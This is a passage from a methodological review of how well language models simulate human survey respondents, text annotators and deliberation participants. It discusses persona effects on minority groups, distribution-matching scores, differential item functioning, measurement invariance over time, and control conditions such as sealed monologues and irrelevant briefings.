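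| Altruism, trust | Women and men in 74 countries | Group gap: too wide | *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*; seven of eight simulations | Flattening may inflate the gap; trust has only one item |
| Patience | 74 countries | Group gap: link to national income weak or reversed | The same eight simulations | The questions may not work equally well in every country |
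| **Default answers** | | | | |
| Loyalty, authority, purity | United States | Average: too low | Kirgis; 21 models | Does not show what happens with a persona |
| Care, fairness, liberty | United States | Average: too high | Kirgis; 21 models | Does not show what happens with a persona |
| Values and opinions overall | Muslims, poorer people and Bulgarians, among others | Average: further from the model's answers | Wightman and colleagues; ten commercial models | Country matters less on the Schwartz items for most models; intercepts differ between countries |

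## Testing simulated annotators

In annotation studies, people judge texts instead of answering questionnaire items. Often no single label is correct, since a comment can offend one careful reader and not another. A test therefore compares the simulated judgments with the share of people in each real group who chose each rating. The judgments in the studies below are mostly about whether a text is offensive, polite, toxic or hateful. These judgments are not values in Schwartz's sense, although a person's values probably affect what offends them.

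### Scoring a distribution

Occhipinti and colleagues take the probability a model gives to each of five ratings and compare these probabilities with the real group's ratings. Their score uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), counted in scale steps:

s = 1 − EMD/4

The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so s runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The EMD is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals of shares, starting from the bottom of the scale. Here are the totals for the comment about abortion laws, which two men rated 2 and two rated 3.

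| Share giving this rating or lower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 70B, no persona | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B, male persona | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Without a persona, the EMD is 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, so s = 1 − 0.97/4 = 0.76. With the male persona, the EMD is 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.35, so s = 0.91. The change in score, Δs, is 0.91 − 0.76 = 0.15. Δs is positive if the persona moved the model toward the group and negative if it moved the model away.

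The female persona also raised the score, by about 0.04, even though it moved the model's average rating further from the real women's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the women's average was 0.375, and the model's fell from 0.62 to 0.05. The score rose because the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which two of the four women had chosen.

### Twenty-three models on three tasks

Occhipinti and colleagues used this score on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text, and each had an instruction-tuned counterpart. The human ratings came from 971 US annotators, who rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness, 1,992 tweets for intimacy and 3,718 emails for politeness. The study reports 43,402 judgments in total, although its counts for the three tasks add up to 47,740. Each persona specified one or two of gender,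 age, race and education.

Models given no persona matched White, college-educated annotators more closely, as mentioned earlier, but that result is an average over the three tasks. The score was higher for White than for Black annotators by 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in instruction-tuned ones, or about 0.36 and 0.19 scale steps. Men and women scored almost the same. The education result depends on the task. On politeness, all 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to college-educated annotators, but on offensiveness, nine were closest to people with at most a high school education.

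These gaps come partly from differences in the number of annotators. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 2 and half would rate it 3, and a model gives exactly these probabilities. The model scores 0.875 if only one member of the group rated the comment, but 0.95 on average if four did. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, so even a perfect simulation would seem to match these groups less well.

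To remove this effect, the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text and recalculated the gaps, averaging over 20 draws. The gaps in base models shrank a lot, and a few reversed. The racial gaps in the instruction-tuned models also shrank but remained in every one.

As a second control, the researchers counted how often a model's most likely rating was the group's most common one. They did this because instruction-tuned models put most of their probability on one or two ratings, while base models spread it over all five, and a spread-out prediction overlaps with almost any human distribution. The racial gaps remained in every instruction-tuned model on this measure too. This is good evidence that the gaps exist in these models, but the size of the gaps is uncertain.

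Adding a persona improved 10 of the 11 base models, with an average gain of 0.014. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five, so the average effect was close to zero. But that average combines opposite effects across demographic groups. Personas moved the instruction-tuned models closer to White annotators, men, and people with a high school or college education, but further from Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees.

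Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.033 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.048). The drop was larger on offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women, or about a third of a scale step. On politeness, no minority persona made the match worse. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also reports that personas often fail for the groups they are meant to represent, but it used the same collection of annotations, so it does not independently confirm the result.

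Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that personas help majority groups and hurt minority groups. This fits their results for race better than their results for education, where personas hurt graduates and helped people with a high school education.

### Separating the group from the default

Δs can be negative even when the model gets the group difference right. Suppose the average offensiveness rating is 0.30 among all real annotators and 0.35 among Black annotators, while a model without a persona gives 0.45. A persona that added the real difference of 0.05 would bring the model to 0.50, increasing its error for Black annotators from 0.10 to 0.15.

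The results for offensiveness were similar. Personas tended to raise the instruction-tuned models' ratings, moving them away from the human ones, and across all models, the more a persona raised the rating, the more the score fell (r = −0.93). On politeness, the models' ratings without personas were too low, at 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so raising them usually improved the score. But only 5 of 11 personas moved the rating in the same direction as the group's actual difference from the average annotator.

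Subtracting one persona's shift from another's cancels the default, as with the European Social Survey personas. The table below shows these differences, calculated from the average shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues report. All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Difference in average rating | Real annotators | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
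| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models exaggerated the difference between Black and White annotators by about half and added a gender difference that real annotators barely showed. On politeness, they reversed the difference between Black and White annotators but got the one between Asian and White annotators nearly right. The Asian persona raised politeness ratings, but the White persona raised them more, so the simulated Asian ratings were still lower than the White ones. The researchers had counted the Asian persona as an error because it raised ratings when Asian annotators gave lower ones.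 These differences are small, and few annotators were Black or Asian, so some could be due to chance.

The matched pairs suggest that instruction tuning causes the uneven effects, because personas improved the base models' scores for every group. This improvement doesn't seem to come only from sharpening flat predictions, since the average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032 when the researchers counted only the most likely rating. It could still have little to do with the groups, because base models overrated offensiveness without a persona and most personas lowered the models' ratings, which would help with almost any group.

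Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, found a compatible effect of later training when they asked models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. This training made the estimates of Google's Gemma 3 12B more consistent but moved them away from women's real judgments. Their variance fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier value, while their average error rose from 0.009 to 0.098.

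Neither a larger model nor a different prompt solved the problem. Larger instruction-tuned models matched annotators better overall, but across all 23 models, size was unrelated to the effect of a persona. The interview format had done slightly better than a direct instruction in the survey test by Lutz and colleagues, but here it lowered the effect of personas on instruction-tuned models by another 0.020 on average, making the effect negative for all 16 groups.

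A further control would show whether adding any description, even an irrelevant one, changes the ratings. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), Schäfer, Combs and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude placebo personas with details such as height, zodiac sign and house number. If a placebo raises offensiveness ratings as much as a demographic persona does, the shift is weak evidence of how the model represents the group. Schäfer and colleagues did report notable effects of gender, race and age.

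### A study that found no consistent bias

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, using three prompts and no personas. They tested whether a model was more likely to give the same label as annotators of a particular gender, race or education level. The estimates ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference between groups, and the group with higher agreement varied by dataset.

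The strongest predictor of agreement between models and annotators was how much the annotators disagreed with each other about the text. This is partly arithmetic, because if people's ratings are spread evenly over five points, any single answer matches only 20% of them. The result shows where models and people disagree, but not which annotators a model agrees with on a disputed text.

The study used no personas, so it tests only the models' defaults and can't contradict the finding that personas hurt some groups. The two studies mostly agree about those defaults on offensiveness and politeness, where they used the same data sources. Brown and colleagues also found that models agreed more with White annotators on both tasks. Like the instruction-tuned models in the newer study, theirs agreed less with college-educated annotators on offensiveness and more on politeness, although some of the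 politeness effects were not statistically significant.

The choice of task therefore explains much of the difference. The models agreed more with non-White annotators only on a separate set of 299 texts, which volunteers had judged for toxicity. The choice of models probably matters less, since the three models favored mostly the same groups within each dataset.

The measures also differ. Brown and colleagues combined all non-White annotators into one group. On politeness, half of the instruction-tuned models in the newer study were closest to Asian annotators, so combining Asian and Black annotators would hide part of the gap for Black annotators. Exact agreement also counts a near miss the same as a large error.

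The remaining disagreement is about how large a gap has to be to matter. On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models' scores for White and Black annotators differed by 0.023. That is negligible for a single comment, but it is about a third of the 0.07 difference between the average ratings of real Black and White annotators, so a researcher studying that difference can't ignore an error of this size.

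Both studies used mainly or only US annotators for the tasks they share. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with annotators from several world regions. When it used the same dataset to describe the models and the annotators, the closest groups varied between models. But when it used three other datasets to describe the models, the models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania.

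### Past labels and values

Personas may also fail because demographics are only weakly related to how a person judges texts. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B on real annotations to see whether it could learn the connection. The 147,297 annotations, by 2,614 people, covered the three tasks above, sentiment, and the safety of chatbot conversations.

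Demographics improved the model's predictions of new labels by people in its training data. An ID number for each person helped much more, and adding demographics to the ID didn't improve predictions further. Demographics barely helped the model predict labels by people who weren't in its training data.

The researchers then compared people who had a unique combination of age, gender, race and education with people who shared a common one. Demographics helped the model predict judgments mainly for the first group. The model had apparently used unusual combinations to identify individual annotators, without learning how people with those demographics judge texts. A simulation tested only on annotators it was trained on could therefore seem to understand how a group judges texts when it has only memorized the judgments of individual members.

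*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well descriptions of people's values predict their ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description of values that could explain them. A smaller model, trained on other people's ratings, then used the description to predict the person's remaining ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information lowered the smaller model's log-loss.

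Past ratings were the most useful, followed by value descriptions and then demographics. The exception was a survey of US political opinions, where demographics were more useful than the descriptions because they included party affiliation. In the four large datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. One of these datasets contained moral judgments, so the result extends beyond toxicity.

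The values in these descriptions were inferred rather than reported by the annotators, so personas built from a Schwartz questionnaire may not show the same improvement. The method also requires past ratings from each person, which a researcher hoping to avoid recruiting annotators won't have.

Models can estimate a group's average judgment well. Amin and colleagues found that a single model estimate of women's average toxicity judgment was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women. They had at least 50 annotators from each group for each of 120 comments, far more than most datasets provide. But a model can estimate each group's average well and still miss the comments on which groups disagree.

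To test this, the researchers calculated the difference between two groups for every comment and correlated it with the difference the model predicted. For women and men, the correlation was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people estimating their own group's judgments. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for human estimates and between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the models. All these correlations are low, so even people found it hard to predict which comments would divide the groups.

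### Differential item functioning in texts

That test doesn't account for how severe a comment is. Researchers can do this by applying the matching idea behind DIF to texts instead of items. They match texts on overall severity and look for those on which a simulated group differs from its human counterpart more than usual.

A Rasch model, a simple kind of item response model, can put texts and annotators on one scale. In an exam, it estimates each person's ability. Where no answer is correct, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) interprets the same number as a person's tendency to label texts as hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a version for several questions about each text:

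log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ − β

The left side is the log odds of choosing rating k instead of the rating just below it. The severity of the text is θ, and δ is higher for questions that only extreme texts satisfy, such as whether a comment calls for genocide. The annotator's general threshold is α, and τₖ is the extra threshold for rating k. The last term, β, is how much the annotator's threshold differs for one kind of text. If β is 0.4 for comments about Muslims, the odds of giving the higher rating are a third lower than for equally severe comments about other groups.

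Sachdeva and Boudol took θ and δ from human ratings and estimated the other terms for nine recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. Their thresholds also varied by target group, differing significantly from the model's general threshold in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Every model had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, while most had a higher one for comments about gay people. The models had no personas, so these are errors relative to human annotators in general.

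Simulated groups can be tested against a pattern found among human annotators of the same collection of comments. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that people were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group, after controlling for how hateful the comments were. Simulated Black annotators should therefore be more sensitive to comments about Black people, by about as much as human Black annotators are.

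Researchers can test this by applying the source × group comparison from the DIF regression to one kind of text. The comparison also removes errors that the model makes for both groups, such as rating all comments about Black people too high.

The matching needs care because one group may dominate the severity estimate. In the offensiveness data, 197 of 262 annotators were White, so a simple average would mostly reflect their judgments. The researcher should give each group equal weight. The rating questions may also work differently across groups. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested invariance in hate speech ratings and found that older and younger annotators answered in different patterns.

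The number of annotators is a harder limit. Suppose ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3. With four annotators per group, the difference between two groups on one text has a standard error of 0.21, so it must exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant. Detecting a difference of 0.07, the average gap between Black and White annotators on offensiveness, would take nearly 290 annotators from each group per text, but the offensiveness data have about eight per comment in total.

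With data like these, researchers can't reliably identify individual texts whose ratings have shifted, but they can pool texts chosen in advance by topic or target. With 100 comments, each rated by four annotators per group, they could detect an average difference of about 0.06 if all the ratings were independent. But each person rated about 50 comments, so the ratings aren't independent, and the standard errors should come from resampling annotators as well as texts.

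## Testing simulated participants in deliberation

Surveys and annotation tasks record a judgment once, but a simulated deliberation also has to reproduce how people's views change and why. A model could match people's starting views by reproducing known survey results and still be wrong about what would change them.

The human data for such a test usually come from deliberative polls. Organizers survey a sample of the public, provide balanced information and time for discussion, and then ask the same questions again.

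### When a question changes its meaning

Discussion can change how people understand a question, and this can look like a change of mind. Suppose one of four items on concern for the environment asks whether people would pay more for clean energy. Before the discussion, its intercept is 3.5 and its loading is 0.8. The participants then learn that "more" could mean adding a fifth to their electricity bill, and the intercept falls to 3.1. Their average answer drops by 0.4 even if they care about the environment as much as before. A researcher who looked only at this item would conclude that concern had fallen by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations.

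An item is invariant over time if its loading and intercept are the same before and after. According to *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, researchers test this much less often than invariance between groups and often just compare the averages.

*Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) applies the factor model to two waves of answers, with patients' ratings of their health as an example. The main difference from comparing two samples is that each item's errors can correlate across waves, because the same people answer twice. If some items have shifted, the researcher lets their parameters differ between waves before comparing the average level of the trait.

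Such shifts may be common among people without mattering much. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, reanalyzed four trials of treatments for insomnia, depression and loss of meaning after cancer. Items shifted in all treated groups and some control groups, but the shifts barely changed the estimated treatment effects. Each group had fewer than 100 people and the questionnaires did not measure values, so the result is only a rough guide to political discussion.

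Simulated participants should reproduce the shift found among people. If the intercept of the energy item falls by 0.4 among people, it should fall by about 0.4 in the simulation. It might not, because the language model's training data probably covered energy costs, so its answers may reflect from the start the interpretation that people reach after deliberating. No published study appears to have tested invariance over time with simulated participants. The studies below compare averages or single answers, so some of the changes they report could be changes in how participants interpret the questions.

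Discussion may also make a person's answers to related questions more consistent with each other. *A different take on the deliberative poll* notes that research on these polls has mostly tracked averages and rarely examined this consistency. Simulated answers are often too consistent before any discussion, which leaves little room for an increase.

### Starting opinions

In the Korean survey described earlier, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the public's by an average of 29 percentage points, and personas with the same profile answered too much alike. The personas also failed to show which groups favor a policy more. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women on housing. The simulation got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Where the real groups differed by more than five points, it was right in 14 of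 39 comparisons and reversed in 19. None of the other five models got the direction right in more than 51 of the 110. If these personas debated each other, the older participants might well argue for what younger Koreans want.

When GPT-6-sol was told only that it was a Korean citizen, the average gap was 39 points per question. Adding sex, age, education and region to the personas reduced the gap to 30 points, but giving them a full life story did not reduce it further, leaving it at 31.

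One way around this problem is to give each simulated participant the real starting opinion of the person it represents. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) did this for 391 people in the UK. Each person rated their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each subject, and rated their views again. When the models were given the real starting views, five of six showed no significant bias toward either side in the final views. When they had to guess the starting views from demographics and personality, all six got the final views wrong.

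The favorable result is weaker than it sounds because errors on different topics partly canceled out. The models were still off by 0.64 to 0.90 points per person on a five-point scale. Real people usually kept their views, but the models changed them too often and by too little. These errors can build up in a debate with several rounds, because each round starts from the simulated opinions of the last. Pohl and colleagues call this buildup simulation drift.

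### Changing sides without hearing anyone

In the Korean debates, each room of six agents usually started with three on each side. The agents chose a side privately before the debate and after each of the three rounds. Depending on the model, 41 to 50% of agents had changed sides by the end.

To test whether the discussion caused this, the researchers ran a sealed monologue, in which the same agents spoke as many times as before but each saw only its own earlier statements. Between 39 and 44% still changed sides. In five of the six models, the average number of agents on each side at the end was within half an agent of the number after a real discussion. The agents' own writing was therefore enough to produce most of the changes.

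Random variation can't explain all of the change. When the researchers repeated the question without letting agents speak, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed (5 to 30% across models), but the rooms stayed close to an even split. After a debate or a monologue, most rooms had a clear majority. On six of seven questions, rooms ended with about the same split whether the agents had started all on one side, all on the other, or evenly divided.

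Hearing others did have a small effect. In individual rooms, the final counts from debate and monologue differed by 0.2 to 0.6 agents more than the counts from two monologue runs did. An agent writing alone may also come up with the arguments its peers would have made, so that hearing them adds nothing. Real people sometimes change their minds while thinking alone too, and because the study had no human monologue group, it doesn't show how much of people's movement depends on discussion. The results still show that an agent changing sides in a simulated debate is not evidence that another agent persuaded it.

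Far fewer agents changed sides when a line in the first speaking prompt reminded them which side they were on. The share who switched fell from 48% to 0% for GPT-6-sol, and from between 40 and 49% to between 1 and 15% for the other models. A researcher could therefore greatly raise or lower the amount of opinion change by rewording the prompt.

Reading the transcripts would not reveal the problem. Two other models scored the debates for respect, the quality of the reasons, and whether speakers responded to each other. Debates in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high on all three as debates in which nearly half the agents did.

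*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated groups with 697 real groups of four Americans, who discussed 107 topics and privately rated their opinions before and after on a six-point scale. The standard deviation of opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among Llama 3.1 8B agents given the same starting opinions. The researchers link this to agents responding too strongly to their partners' views. But someone with an extreme view usually has a more moderate partner, so an agent that drifts toward the middle whatever its partner says will also seem to follow its partner. Having agents write monologues without seeing their partners' messages would separate these explanations.

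It also helps to check whether discussion changes the order of participants from most to least in favor. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) distinguishes such changes from those that only narrow or widen the spread of opinions. If everyone moves halfway to the group's average, the spread shrinks but the order stays the same. The paper treats a new order as a possible sign that people engaged with the arguments. A simulation could match the human change in spread without reproducing the change in order.

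### The Shin-Kori panel

The 2017 citizens' panel on two South Korean nuclear reactors lets researchers compare simulated participants with a full deliberation. Jang and colleagues ran the debates and monologues again with 498 agents built from real survey records. The table shows what share of those who took a side wanted to resume construction.

| Support for resuming (%) | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue |
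|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The panel's support stayed near 59% during the three-day session, while all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. The monologue gave the same majority in every model.

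The agents did better at ranking groups here than in the policy survey. In the 21 comparisons where two real groups differed by more than five points before receiving the information, the models ranked the groups correctly 17 to 21 times. These profiles included party affiliation, which probably helped. But simulated support within each group was off by an average of 10 to 32 points, depending on the model.

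The panel's steady 59% leaves out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When the agents could also choose "undecided", between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model. A simulation that forces everyone to pick a side can't show undecided people making up their minds, which was the main change in this panel.

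All six models correctly gave the panel's recommendation when asked directly, but memory doesn't explain the results, because it should have pushed the agents toward resuming construction. Replacing the plant's name with an invented one brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real one. The panel heard and questioned experts and had moderators, while the agents read summaries of a few hundred characters per side and spoke for two to four sentences at a time. Each agent received only the age, sex, province, occupation and party of the person it represented. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a question before answering. A more detailed simulation might do better, so these results are stronger evidence against this procedure than against simulated deliberation in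 general. But the limited discussion can't explain the models' wrong starting opinions, which came before it.

### Hostility between parties

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered US voters. They gave five models a persona for each voter, with 13 facts such as party, age and income (three of the models answered for only 100 of them). The models answered questions before and after reading balanced briefing materials. The researchers sort the results into four types:

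- match: the simulated change has the same direction as the human one and a similar size;
- overshoot: the direction is right, but the change is too large;
- reversal: the change goes the opposite way;
- rigidity: there is almost no change.

The clearest failures were on five items about supporters of the other party, such as whether they think clearly. Answers were on a scale from 0 to 10, and Wali and Tayyab treat a higher average as greater hostility.

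| | Average change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

By these figures, three models moved in the same direction as people but five to seven times as far. But one of the five items asks whether the other side has good reasons for its views, so agreeing with it indicates less hostility. People's agreement with this item rose by 1.01, which the average wrongly counts as more hostility. Reverse-scoring the item changes the human figure to −0.62, Gemini's to −1.31 and GPT-5.1's to +0.53. Gemini's change is then about twice the human one instead of 6.5 times, and the ratios for Claude and Llama would probably shrink too, but GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from people.

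The human changes were also uneven. Agreement that the other side doesn't think clearly fell by 1.41, while agreement that it doesn't know enough fell by only 0.01. Over 430 people answered each item twice, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The items may depend on hostility to different degrees, or some may have changed meaning. After days of briefings and discussion, for example, people may have a higher standard for knowing "enough". The human data are public, so researchers could test the items for invariance over time. Such a test matters here because GPT-5.1's largest increase, 1.28 points, was on the item that barely changed among people.

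As a control, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. The average then fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, which fits the data. But the control also shows that long text on unrelated topics can move the answers by more than three times the uncorrected human change. More than half of Gemini's apparent softening occurred without any political information. After subtracting the control, the effect of political content is −0.61 for Gemini and +1.25 for GPT-5.1.

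The original items say only "those people", which is ambiguous for the 200 independents, and GPT-5.1's increase was largest for them. When the researchers named the opposing party and left out independents, the increase was 0.24. They also asked personas about their own party. GPT-5.1's average fell by 1.09 and Gemini's rose by 0.42, which Wali and Tayyab interpret as Gemini favoring the persona's own party. Since four of the five items are criticisms, a rise more likely means the personas became more critical of their own side. The study reports no human answers to this version, so we can't tell which model is closer to people.

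The treatments also differed, because the voters spent time in moderated groups and questioned experts, while the agents only read. Adding replies from simulated peers reduced GPT-5.1's change from +0.50 to +0.17 but nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot. The models could output only a number, and GPT-5.1 ran with reasoning off. Asking Gemini to reason before answering removed its reversals on individual items but not the overshoot. The models are also older than most of those in the Korean study.

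The average change can be small even when many people change their answers. The voters' answers to these items moved by an average of 2.09 points in one direction or the other, but most of that movement canceled out, leaving a net change of −0.21. A simulation in which everyone moved by exactly −0.21 would match that net change. *DeliberationBench* (2026) shows that averages can also match when the spread of views changes differently. After people talked with language models about 65 policy questions, their average views had shifted much as averages had in earlier deliberative polls. But on the questions from America in One Room, the standard deviation of their views rose by 0.11, while in the poll it had fallen by 0.13.

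### Changing for the same reasons

A researcher can vary the arguments in a deliberation and see whether people and models respond to the same ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight models played the person who had posted and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the person's mind and one that had not. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. It was about the same for posts about values as for posts about facts or policies.

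Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Replies that brought in new material worked better on people, but the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The study did not test how well other people could predict what changed a poster's mind, so human accuracy at this is unknown and may be low.

Pohl and colleagues found a similar result when participants ranked the comments they had read by how convincing they were. The models' rankings were unrelated to those of the people they simulated, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. This is partly because people disagreed about which comments were convincing, which leaves little for a model to predict. But the models ranked the comments much the same way whichever persona they had.

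Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori agent a statement opposing its current position and varied only the stated source. GPT-6-sol agents changed sides 93% of the time when the prompt presented the statement as their own last turn, 75% when it named no source, 34% when it named an expert and 18% when it named another participant. All six models gave less weight to a participant than to an unnamed source. Real panelists might also trust experts more than each other, but nobody knows by how much without a human version of the test. The strong effect of presenting the statement as the agent's own helps explain the monologue results, because it suggests that agents mostly stay consistent with whatever they seem to have said before.

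### Using debates to find arguments

Simulated debates may still be useful for listing arguments before a real deliberation, even if the agents don't hold opinions in the same proportions as the public. An organizer could use the list to check whether the briefing materials leave anything out. In the Korean debates, the average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides.

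Jang and colleagues suggest this use but could not test it, because their surveys recorded opinions, not arguments. A fair test would compare the simulated arguments with transcripts of a real deliberation and count how many of the human arguments the simulation reproduces, especially those made by small groups. It should also include a simple baseline in which the model lists arguments for each side in response to a single prompt. Sealed monologues scored at least as high as debates for the quality of their reasons, so the debate may add little. Whatever the result, the number of agents who make an argument is not evidence of how many people would make it.

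### A test sequence

Wali and Tayyab recommend starting with a small real deliberation on the same subject. A researcher can then use its data to run the following tests in order, starting with the one that requires the fewest resources.

1. *Compare starting opinions.* Include an "undecided" option and check the direction of group differences. If the simulation fails, it can't stand in for the public. The researcher can still test how opinions change by giving each agent a real person's starting view.
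2. *Ask again without any new text.* The answers that change show how much movement is random.
3. *Give an irrelevant briefing.* Use a text of the same length as the real briefing, and subtract its effect.
4. *Run sealed monologues.* Use the same agents and number of turns, with and without a reminder of each agent's starting side. If opinions end up in the same place as after the debate, the researcher shouldn't attribute the change to discussion. Agents in one room influence each other, so the standard errors should come from resampling whole rooms.
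5. *Compare the changes with people's.* Look at each item's direction and size, the share of people who changed, the spread and the order of opinions. Compare individual predictions with a baseline in which nobody changes. Its average error equals the average size of people's changes, or 2.09 points on the party items in America in One Room.
6. *Vary the arguments and their sources.* Give people and agents the same versions and compare which ones change their answers.
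7. *Test invariance over time.* This requires several items per value, before and after, from both people and agents. Items that shift among people should shift by about as much in the simulation.
8. *Repeat the comparison for sensitive subjects.* GPT-5.1 reversed the human change on 12 of 47 policy items but on four of the five items about the other party, so an average over all questions would have hidden its worst errors.

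## What to do when a simulation fails the test

A simulation that fails the test can still be useful. If one item in a scale has shifted, the researcher can often work around it. If the items no longer measure the same value, the simulated answers can't support any claim about that value, and the researcher needs answers from people.

### Freeing or dropping items

When most items on a scale work the same way for real and simulated people, the researcher can let the two groups have different intercepts or loadings on the items that differ, while holding the rest equal. Psychometricians call the result partial invariance. Davidov and colleagues, for example, let five items have different intercepts in Denmark and Spain.

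In the earlier example with four tradition items, the language model rated only the religious-customs item too high, by half a point. Freeing that item's intercept means that the other three items determine the trait difference, which is then correctly estimated as 0. This corrects only the latent trait, so a plain average of the four items would still be 0.5/4 = 0.125 points too high for the simulated people.

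At least two items per value should keep equal loadings and intercepts. If only one does, it fits perfectly whatever the trait difference is, so it can't reveal a mistake. The older European Social Survey scale has only two items each for security, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, so freeing one leaves nothing to check the other against.

Dropping the shifted items is simpler but can change what the scale measures. Suppose a tradition scale has two items about religion and two about family customs. Real conservatives score 1.0 point higher than real liberals on the religious items and 0.2 higher on the family items, so the overall gap is 0.6. If the simulation distorts both religious items and the researcher drops them, the gap among real people falls to 0.2. The scale now measures attachment to family customs, so the researcher should rename it. Freeing the two items instead causes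 a milder version of this problem. They still help define the trait, but only the family items determine the difference in averages.

To check for such a change, the researcher can score the real people on both the full and the shortened scale and compare the gaps between groups. The researcher should also choose the items on half of the data and test them on the other half, because dropping items until the test passes will produce a scale that makes the simulation look more accurate than it is.

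### Personas built from values

Rewording the prompt is the easiest fix, but it often does little. Song and Hong, for example, tried several prompt changes, and none restored the missing low scores. Giving the model more information about each person looks more promising.

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from real people's answers to the World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. They turned each answer into a short description, then had 12 models answer 35 other survey questions for ten countries.

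For most combinations of model and country, these personas predicted national averages better than a country name or demographic facts did. The gains were largest for countries that training data cover poorly, such as Ghana. Describing values in words also worked better than listing the person's survey answers.

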